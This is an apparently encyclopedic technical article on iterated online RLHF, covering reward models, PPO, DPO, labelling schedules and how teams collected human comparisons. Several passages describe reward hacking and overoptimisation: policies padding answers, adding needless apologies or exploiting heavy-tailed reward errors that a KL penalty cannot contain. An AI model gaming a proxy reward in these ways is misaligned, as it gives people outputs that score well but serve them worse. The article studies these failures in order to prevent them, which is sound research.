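# Repeated rounds of human feedback on a language model's latest outputs (iterated online RLHF)

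## Training from human comparisons, once and in rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. For language models, the judgements are mostly comparisons, in which people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to write responses that the second model scores highly. A developer can do this once, or can collect new comparisons on the improved model's responses and train again. The repeated version is called iterated online RLHF. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing it with open models, credits two projects with showing its value: Anthropic's assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) and Meta's chat models in *Llama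 2* (2023).

RLHF suits goals that people can judge but can't define precisely. There is no formula for a funny reply, but most people can tell which of two replies is funnier. Developers now use RLHF as one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists three methods they apply after a model's initial training on large amounts of text: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF is the main way to fine-tune on human preferences.

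### Policies, comparisons and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a policy for which the situation is the prompt plus the text produced so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives π(y|x), the probability that policy π answers prompt x with response y. A response is "on-policy" if it comes from the policy now in training rather than an older or different model.

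A comparison is one person's judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues showed crowdworkers two candidate replies at each turn of a chat, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two. The crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest reply and marked how strongly they preferred it. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so each record consisted of a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Other teams collected more comparisons at a time. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

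One reason to ask people to compare outputs, rather than give each a mark out of ten, is that absolute scores can be inconsistent. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried absolute scores early in their work on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* and found that people struggled to give them consistently.

The reward model turns these choices into scores. Developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in a layer that produces a single number. A prompt and a response go in, and a score r comes out. (Anthropic's 2022 paper uses the name "preference model" for the same thing.) The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

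P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will pick each half the time. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), so people should pick A 73% of the time. If A scores two points more, they should pick it 88% of the time.

To train the model, developers adjust it so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison the quantity to minimise is

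loss = log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner)))

which is the form in an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the model puts A one point ahead. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31; if the person picks B, it is 1.31. The size of the correction to the score gap equals the probability the model had given to the other outcome, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Comparisons that the model already predicts with confidence therefore teach it very little.

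An Elo score, as used in chess, is a rating fitted to wins and losses. A player who leads by d points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games. (The 2022 Anthropic paper prints this exponent without its minus sign.) Matching this formula to the one for reward shows that one point of reward equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. Bai and colleagues treat the scales as interchangeable in principle but report Elo for what crowdworkers chose and preference-model scores for what the model predicted they would choose, so readers can see when the predictions differ from the choices.

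Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, because adding five to every score changes none of its predictions. Teams therefore fix the zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. Raw scores from different rounds' reward models also can't be compared to measure progress unless someone has put them on a common scale.

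Giving every response a single score assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point to evidence that human choices break this rule, especially when the data pool many people. They also note that reward models of this kind predict only around 70% of choices correctly, but InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and such disagreement limits how accurate any model can be. As better evidence, they trained a Bradley–Terry model and a model that takes both responses as input together, from the same starting point and on the same data. The joint model did six to seven points better on reasoning questions and about the same elsewhere. The Bradley–Terry loss is still used. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account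 of Meta's social chat models, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) use it to train the reward model that guides reinforcement learning, and add a joint model for evaluation.

### From scores to a better policy

The classic way to use the scores is reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores the finished text, and PPO makes the tokens of well-scoring responses more likely and those of poorly scoring ones less likely, in small steps. Left alone, this leads to overoptimisation: the score keeps rising while real human preference stalls or falls. So developers subtract a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the supervised model that training started from:

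R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Averaged over the policy's responses, this penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so it is called the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles. At that setting, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.23 points. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

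Rejection sampling is cruder than PPO and easier to run. The developer draws several responses to a prompt, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the policy on it as if it were an example answer written by a person. *Llama 2* contrasts the two methods by breadth, since rejection sampling draws K responses per prompt and PPO draws one. Rejection sampling also takes all its samples from the policy at the start of the step, whereas PPO samples from the policy as it is being updated. Rejection sampling can also improve responses without fine-tuning the policy. Anthropic used it this way with crowdworkers, most often showing them the best of 16 samples.

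Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, does away with the separate reward model. It starts from a fact that Ziegler and colleagues had already used: for a given reward, the best possible policy under a KL penalty is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x), where c depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so c cancels from the difference between their scores. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

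loss = log(1 + exp( β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) − β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) ))

Each π is the probability of that response given the prompt. The comparisons now train the policy directly, by raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) notes that online variants generate new responses during training to deal with distribution shift, the drift of the policy's responses away from those in the data. A project can also combine methods. Nie and colleagues run supervised fine-tuning on a rejection-sampling set, then DPO, then reinforcement learning within one development cycle.

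### The loop

Before the first round, a developer has a supervised model to serve as the first policy, a set of prompts, and perhaps some older comparisons. A round then goes as follows.

1. Sample responses. The latest policy and a set of prompts go in. Two or more responses to each prompt come out.
2. Collect comparisons. Those responses go to people. Their choices come back as fresh labels, meaning new human comparisons on the latest policy's outputs.
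3. Retrain the reward model. The fresh labels go in together with the older ones. An updated reward model comes out.
4. Train a new policy. The updated reward model, a set of prompts and a starting model go in. A new policy comes out and returns to step 1.

With plain DPO, steps 3 and 4 merge. Step 4 often produces several candidates for the next model, including snapshots of the policy saved at different points in training. Nie and colleagues ran a set of evaluations on their candidates before choosing which one to deploy.

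The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the loop in its simplest form, where each pass samples one prompt and two responses, adds a single comparison to the dataset, and updates everything. Real projects gather thousands of comparisons before they retrain, and some repeated the loop less than their diagrams suggest. The InstructGPT paper states that its comparison and training steps can repeat indefinitely, but also that most of its comparisons came from supervised models, with only some from policies trained with PPO. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) had already used many iterations of comparisons on the current best policy. Repetition is now common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely stop at a single pass, and Nie and colleagues report 15 successive versions of their models.

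### Three schedules, and what "online" means

How often people give labels, relative to how often the models change, is a separate choice from the training method. The Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares three schedules.

The simplest form of RLHF uses a static dataset. People compare responses from the initial policy, a reward model trains on those comparisons, and the policy then trains against the fixed reward model.

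When comparisons are collected in large rounds, labelling and training alternate. In the DeepMind experiments, each round consisted of 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 in all. After each round, the team retrained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and retrained the policy, starting both from their original weights. Shorter rounds give better results, according to Asghari and colleagues, but each extra round requires training two more models, which takes more computation.

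In the interleaved schedule, labelling continues while the models train. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this schedule for video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They ran policy training, human comparisons and reward model training in parallel. Asghari and colleagues update the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues applied the interleaved schedule to a language model with human labellers. They trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning began and 19 more times during it, and training paused whenever the labellers fell behind.

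Ziegler and colleagues had trouble collecting comparisons continuously while the model trained. A bug in any one part stopped the whole system, and it was hard to test a part by itself. By the time they identified a careless labeller, they might already have trained the reward model on some of that person's choices. They concluded that collecting comparisons in batches was the right middle ground between collecting them continuously and collecting them all before training. Stiennon and colleagues moved to batches the following year.

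Researchers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending out large batches and retraining on all the data so far, and called this "offline". Two years later, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did much the same thing and called it "online", though they acknowledge that the word normally implies updating one model continuously, whereas they trained a new model in each iteration. Asghari and colleagues call Anthropic's arrangement "periodic" and reserve "online" for interleaved training. In Anthropic's sense, then, "iterated online RLHF" means collecting feedback in large batches over successive rounds.

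### Who gives the labels

The term "online" also doesn't specify who judges the responses. A round can include new responses without new human judgments, because a model can make the comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, a language model uses written principles to pick the better response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that AI feedback is easy to scale but may pass on the biases of the model that judges. Many products also record what users do. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but they relied mainly on comparisons from trained annotators because the behavioural signals were noisy.

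Research on the loop itself often uses no human labellers, because paying people to label every experimental run would be expensive. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a large "gold" reward model stands in for people, and smaller reward models learn from its choices. Asghari and colleagues use a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They score both responses with it, convert the gap between the scores into a probability using the Bradley–Terry formula, and draw a choice at random with that probability. A simulated judge like this makes it cheap to compare schedules under equal conditions, but it is more consistent than a person. It can make mistakes, but its underlying preferences are never circular and stay the same in every round.

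## Why a reward model trained once goes out of date

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that one policy wrote at one time. Training then changes the policy but not the reward model, which causes two problems. First, the new policy writes responses unlike the ones people compared, and the reward model scores these less reliably. Second, training favours responses that score well, including those the reward model overrates. The problems are distinct, because some overrating would remain even if the policy never wrote new kinds of responses.

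### Unfamiliar responses

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to about 300 words and lose patience after that. The first policy writes between 50 and 200 words, so the longer answer tends to win, and the reward model learns that longer is better. This is correct for the responses in its training data. Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for longer answers, and it is soon writing 600 words. The reward model's scores keep rising, even though the answers are now much longer than people like.

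Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as their example of this failure. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this problem the "reward-model generalization gap", meaning the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the kind of responses it trained on and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's responses. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from the original data, but this can't detect the gap. They can measure it by testing an old reward model on comparisons from a later batch.

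Bai and colleagues at Anthropic give an example of a reward model going wrong on unfamiliar text. They trained their preference models only on responses written by language models, then tested them on examples written by people. One example was a question about how US presidential elections work. The first answer was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search Google, and the second was fluent and detailed but gave the wrong number of electors. The preference models scored the fluent answer much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that the human-written answer was unlike anything in the training data. They may be right, but they also say they didn't expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, so the models may simply have learned to favor confident answers.

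It is tempting to think that enough comparisons would solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that more comparisons of the old kind may not. Write L₁(θ) for the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses from the first policy, and Lᵢ(θ) for its average loss on pairs from the policy after some training. With unlimited data from the first policy, training finds the parameters θ° that make L₁ as small as possible. The current policy needs the parameters θ* that make Lᵢ as small as possible. By definition,

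Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

and collecting more of the first policy's responses doesn't close the difference, because θ° is already the best that such data can give.

The argument assumes that the reward model can't reproduce human judgement exactly, which is reasonable because nobody expects a perfect match. If it could, the same parameters would be best for every policy. An imperfect reward model is like a straight line fitted to a curve, where the best line depends on which part of the curve you fit. The argument doesn't show how large the loss is in practice.

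### Overrated responses

An example with a fixed policy isolates the effect of selection. Suppose each response's true quality is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the reward model's score is that quality plus an error drawn independently from the same distribution. The error averages zero on a random response. Selection here means drawing 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

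1. Quality and error each have variance 1, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.
2. The best of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.
3. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so on average each supplies half of the winning score. True quality is therefore only 1.25.

The reward model has no bias across responses in general, yet it overrates the chosen response by 1.25 points on average. In a large pool, the response with the highest score is usually both good and lucky. Gao and colleagues give the general rule. When quality and error are independent and normal with mean zero,

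expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

New labels might halve the error variance. Quality would then account for two thirds of the winning score instead of half. The winning score would average about 2.16, and the winning response's true quality about 1.44. The score would fall even though the response improved, which is another reason not to compare raw scores from different rounds.

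With this kind of error, choosing from more responses still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. Choosing from 1,000 responses instead of 16 gives a score of 4.58 and a quality of 2.29. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, so they conclude that there must also be another cause. One candidate is systematic error, which follows some feature of the response, such as its length. Another is heavy-tailed error, where extreme mistakes are much more common than under a normal distribution.

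A fall can happen if we change the illustration so that one response in every 1,000 contains something the reward model overrates by an extra 10 points, with everything else unchanged. The table gives averages for the chosen response.

| Responses drawn | Score, normal error only | Quality, normal error only | Score, with the rare flaw | Quality, with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.62 | 1.23 |
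| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |

The flaw hardly matters with 16 draws, but with 1,000, at least one flawed response turns up 63% of the time and almost always gets the highest score. As the number of draws rises from 100 to 1,000, the score doubles and quality drops by 40%. The flaw would also be hard to find in advance, because a developer who read 300 random responses would have about a 74% chance of never seeing it.

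Even here, quality stays above zero, the average for a random response. If errors are independent of quality, picking the response with the top score can't do worse on average than picking at random, because higher quality can only raise a response's chance of getting that score. A policy can end up worse than it started only if the responses the reward model overrates are worse than average, as padded answers are.

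*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can raise its score under such a model by adding apologies, even where none is needed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the KL penalty, which is meant to limit the damage, fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reference model writes some response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 10,000. A policy that writes it once in a thousand times gains about 10 points of average score, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.006 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The other 999 responses are no better or worse than before, so the policy can keep the penalty small and raise its score enormously without improving.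 An error of that size would be unusual, but the example shows that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a high score reflects better responses.

### Labels at the start or throughout

Christiano and colleagues ran the first clear experiment on this in 2017, before chat assistants. Their agents learned from comparisons of short video clips, which were normally collected throughout training. In the experiment, they collected comparisons only at the beginning. They used 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task, averaging results over five runs, and 5,500 for each Atari game, averaging over three. A program made the choices, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward.

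The agents with only early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses points constantly and rarely wins one, so the early clips probably taught the reward model a lot about losing and little about scoring. Human error can't explain this, because no humans were involved. However, these agents started out acting at random, so their behaviour changed far more during training than that of a language model, which can already write fluently when RLHF begins.

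Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a language model, with human labellers. They trained one summarisation policy with 60,000 labels that they collected as the policy changed, and another with 60,000 labels on the original model's outputs alone. Three labellers then voted on which policy's summary was better for 1,024 test articles or posts from each dataset.

For TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, their paper's introduction states that labellers preferred the policy with online collection 71% of the time, but the results table gives 64%. For news articles, the table gives 65%. The policy without later labels often wrote inaccurate summaries.

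Both figures should be treated with caution. In the same table, the policy with 60,000 online labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time on TL;DR. The extra labels are unlikely to have made the policy worse, so single training runs probably differ by about ten points by chance, and 64% is only 14 points above even. The agreement between the two datasets makes the result somewhat more credible. But the labellers also tended to reward copied text, so their votes measure quality imperfectly.

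Online collection made almost no difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 labels each, the policies trained with and without it tied on cheerfulness, and the online one won 52% of the time on description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data, and policies with 5,000 and 20,000 labels did about equally well. The continuations were only about 24 tokens long, which probably also left less room for the policy to drift into unfamiliar text.

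### Anthropic's tests

Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimisation without collecting new labels. They split their static dataset in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained policies against one preference model and scored the policies' responses with both. The two models gave similar scores until a policy had generated about 150,000 responses during reinforcement learning. After that, the preference model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger preference models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

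In the normal illustration, this works if the two models' errors are independent, because the second model then does not tend to overrate the response that the first one picked. It scores the best of 16 at 1.25 on average, which is the true quality. But if half of the error variance is shared, the second model's score averages 1.87, and the test misses half of the overrating. Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive for this reason. Both halves came from the same policies and the same crowdworkers, so some shared error is likely, and the true divergence may have begun earlier than the test suggests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to check policies with tests that are independent of the reward model used in training, and to look for responses with very high rewards but weak support elsewhere.

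Bai and colleagues also found that their preference models were less accurate when both responses scored highly. When they kept only comparisons in which both scores exceeded a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. This matters because a trained policy mostly writes high-scoring responses. They list three possible reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two responses that both score highly will have similar scores. New comparisons could directly fix only the shortage of data. They still believed that this shortage made the models less reliable at high scores, and this was their main reason for collecting comparisons on newer policies.

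A later measurement is similarly ambiguous. In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the current policy and recorded the difference between their scores. These differences became less spread out as training went on, and they conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to tell responses apart. However, reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses more alike, and similar responses should get similar scores.

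### How far a fixed reward model can take a policy

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation from start to finish in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the measure of true quality.

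Quality rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the results:

best of n: quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they run out. For best of n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

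Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A KL penalty didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from the initial policy and acted much like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

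They also worked out what repeated rounds might do. Suppose a policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, and suppose α and β stay the same. Adding up the steps gives

quality = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds therefore adds βd log k. A second round adds 0.69βd, a third adds another 0.41βd, and a fourth another 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* later found a similar pattern in simulation, with less overoptimisation in each round but gains that began to level off after three. Because the formula holds α constant, extra rounds don't reduce the ordinary overrating that Gao and colleagues associate with α. But if new labels also make the reward model more accurate, as in the example with half the error variance, α should improve too.

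Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the qualities of different responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

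gain in quality ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m). Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from the initial policy can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation.

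The limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling to 600,000 adds less than 3%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. For their smallest learned reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

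These results apply to comparisons chosen without any knowledge of which responses are good. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work both human labels and adaptive collection, in which earlier answers guide later questions. They also assume that the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another. Repeated rounds rely on the opposite, since a policy trained on one batch is supposed to write better responses for the next.

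Ackermann and colleagues tried to update the reward model without new labels by retraining it on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to write. On TL;DR, a one-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. With their method, which used three stages of training, the win rate was 73.6%. On chat data, the same policy's win rate rose only from 21.3% to 24.5%.

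The reweighting may account for only part of the improvement. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a separate test with a single run of each variant, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. To keep the weights stable, the researchers also had to raise them to the power 0.001, which shrinks a ratio of 1,000,000 to 1.014. Reweighting can't supply human judgements of responses that are missing from the old data, and Ackermann and colleagues present it as a cheaper substitute for asking people to compare new responses.

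## Which responses people compared, and how often

In the simplest design, the latest policy answers each prompt twice and people pick the better answer. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* describes nearly this, with labellers choosing between two outputs of the model that OpenAI was about to train further. Other teams mixed in responses from older policies or supervised models, or text written by people. Some of this mixing was deliberate, and some happened because the researchers were still working out what to do.

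### From the first model to the latest

Anthropic collected its comparisons in three stages. In the first, crowdworkers saw responses from only one model, a 52-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned by context distillation. This method trains a model to behave without a long prompt as it would with one. Here the prompt consisted of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. Crowdworkers made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with this model and another 42,000 in red-teaming, where they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

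Bai and colleagues then trained a preference model on these comparisons and used it for rejection sampling from the distilled model, usually with 16 samples. This stage produced 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 from red-teaming. It also slowed the chat, so Anthropic raised the crowdworkers' pay.

Rejection sampling gives better responses than the first policy usually produces, and it needs no further training, but it doesn't move far from that policy. Stiennon and colleagues, who also used it, give the KL divergence between the best of N samples and the original policy as log N − (N − 1)/N. That is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and only 5.2 for 512. Their final policies, trained with PPO, were 14 and 18 nats away from where they started. So people who compare rejection samples don't see much of what reinforcement learning will later produce.

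In the last stage, Anthropic showed crowdworkers responses from a series of policies trained with reinforcement learning. The crowdworkers made 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness, which is less than a fifth of the helpfulness data. A conversation usually contained about four comparisons, so the online stage included roughly 5,500 conversations. Because this stage had no red-teaming, the preference models learned about harmlessness almost entirely from the first model's replies.

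Another gap in the red-teaming data was that it contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests after the first turn. In both tasks, the reply that a crowdworker chose became part of the conversation. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations, where crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply, tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues recommend that other teams have red-teamers choose the better reply instead.

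For Llama 2-Chat, Meta's annotators wrote adversarial prompts, chose the response they preferred, and marked whether each response was safe. Meta excluded comparisons where people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. According to *Llama 2*, both responses were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons, only the preferred response was safe in 18%, and both were unsafe in 35%. When both were unsafe, the label shows only which response was less bad.

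OpenAI's summarisation project drew on a wider mix of sources. Stiennon and colleagues trained four successive reward models, or pairs of reward models of different sizes, each on all the labels they had so far, and recorded what each step added.

| Step | New comparisons | New sources of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | A supervised model and the Reddit users' own summaries |
| 2 | 31,124 | Newer supervised models, and the best of 8 samples |
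| 3 | 5,231 | The first PPO policy, and the best of 63 samples |
| 4 | 17,564 | Three more PPO policies, and the best of up to 512 samples |

Only 23% of all these comparisons included a summary from a PPO policy, so most of this project's data, like InstructGPT's, came from other sources. In the fourth step, however, 69% of the comparisons included a PPO policy, and in about half of them both summaries came from the same one. Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan and sampled from whichever policies seemed best at the time.

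For CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues either sampled alternative responses from a pool of policies or had a model rewrite a response according to experts' instructions. They then filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer these features for their own sake. The rewritten responses are off-policy, and they let people compare text that no current policy would write, which helps if the policies all share a flaw.

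### Keeping the responses varied

Reinforcement learning narrows the range of what a policy writes because it shifts probability toward higher-scoring responses. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two replies are equally likely at the start and one scores 0.01 points higher. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer that reply 50.25% of the time, so the two are practically tied. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes the higher-scoring reply about 1.1 times as often as the other. With β at 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used, it does so about 22,000 times as often. Real training stops well short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction.

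Once a policy stops writing a certain kind of response, raters no longer see those responses, so the next reward model gets no new labels for them. If they were good and the old reward model underrated them, the mistake can persist for any number of rounds.

Anthropic tried to keep the responses varied by showing people several models at once. In the online stage, Bai and colleagues deployed snapshots from different points in reinforcement learning and from different rounds, as well as models trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. An early snapshot has had less time to narrow its range of responses than a late one, and two policies trained against different preference models have probably narrowed theirs in different ways. Bai and colleagues describe this as a partial solution, and elsewhere say only that it "perhaps" made the data more diverse. One drawback is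 that a label on an old snapshot's reply may be less relevant to the policy trained next.

To vary the responses, Meta took each pair from two different variants of the model and also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. A model gives nearly the same answer every time at a low temperature, and its answers differ more and contain more mistakes as the temperature rises.

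Raising the temperature doesn't always restore variety. The Llama 2 team gave its models ten creative prompts and ten factual ones, sampled 25 responses to each at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured how much the responses overlapped. On creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, later RLHF versions still became more varied as the temperature rose, much like the supervised model. On factual prompts, they increasingly gave the same answer whatever the temperature. Some of this loss is welcome, because a question about a capital city has only one right answer. But comparing near-identical answers wastes an annotator's time, and a team that samples both responses from one policy will get more such pairs as training goes on.

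Showing several models at once also lets the same labels measure progress. When Meta had a new version of Llama 2-Chat, it kept the previous version in the pool for the next batch. *Llama 2* describes the resulting test of new against old as "free", because annotators were going to compare pairs of responses anyway. Anthropic likewise computed Elo scores from chats in which two models each supplied one reply per turn, and added those comparisons to its training data.

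A free check of this kind can be quite precise. If a tenth of Meta's last batch, or about 25,000 comparisons, had compared the new version with the old one, they would have measured the win rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, assuming the comparisons were independent. They aren't fully independent, because several come from the same conversation and the same annotator.

Comparing models over several turns of conversation can also bias the result. If the conversation always continues from the winning reply, the better model shapes most of it, and both models must then continue from text that suits the better one. When Nie and colleagues compared new models with old ones before their public launch, they avoided this by continuing the chat from a randomly chosen reply, regardless of the annotator's preference.

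### Choosing the prompts

Anthropic had crowdworkers write their own messages about anything they liked, but discouraged repetition. It hoped that a varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. Meta also had annotators write the prompts, and asked them to compare only two responses per prompt so that it could cover as many prompts as possible.

*Llama 2* had annotators write fairly simple prompts in the first batches, then move on to more complex prompts and new skills. As evidence that later prompts were harder, the paper reports that the median and maximum reward scores of models' answers gradually fell from one batch of prompts to the next.

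Lower scores may not mean harder prompts, though. Nie and colleagues tried using low average reward to find difficult prompts but gave up because their reward model systematically gave longer conversations lower scores. The prompts chosen this way included four times too many romantic and other role-playing chats. Meta's later batches did contain longer examples, averaging 1,008 tokens in the last batch and 547 in the first. The prompts may well have become harder, since Meta asked for harder ones, but the scores are weak evidence that they did.

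Those longer examples seem to reflect longer responses from the model, which grew from 159 tokens to 259. *Llama 2* attributes them to a deliberate effort to collect more conversations with several turns, but its statistics show an average of 4.4 turns in the first batch, 3.6 in the eighth and 4.3 in the last. A reward model trained only on the early batches would have had to judge responses more than 60% longer than the ones it had learned from.

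OpenAI's book project needed a curriculum because its labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book, so they couldn't read one for every comparison. The team split each book into about 200 passages and had a model summarise each passage. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated the process until it had a summary of the whole book.

Above the bottom level, therefore, a model wrote the text to be summarised. If its summaries of the passages were bad, comparing summaries of those summaries would waste the labellers' time. So labellers started with passages from the opening of each book, added the first summary of summaries when the results looked reasonable, and eventually worked on every level. The researchers had no fixed rule for moving on and did so whenever they judged the model good enough.

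In this set-up, a round of training changes the prompts as well as the responses, because the new model writes different summaries for the next level to summarize. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* calls this auto-induced distributional shift. The shift wasn't entirely harmful, since further rounds of training on the passages generally led to better-rated summaries one level up, although the team didn't measure this systematically. Something similar happens in multi-turn chat, where a new model's earlier replies are part of the prompt for its later ones.

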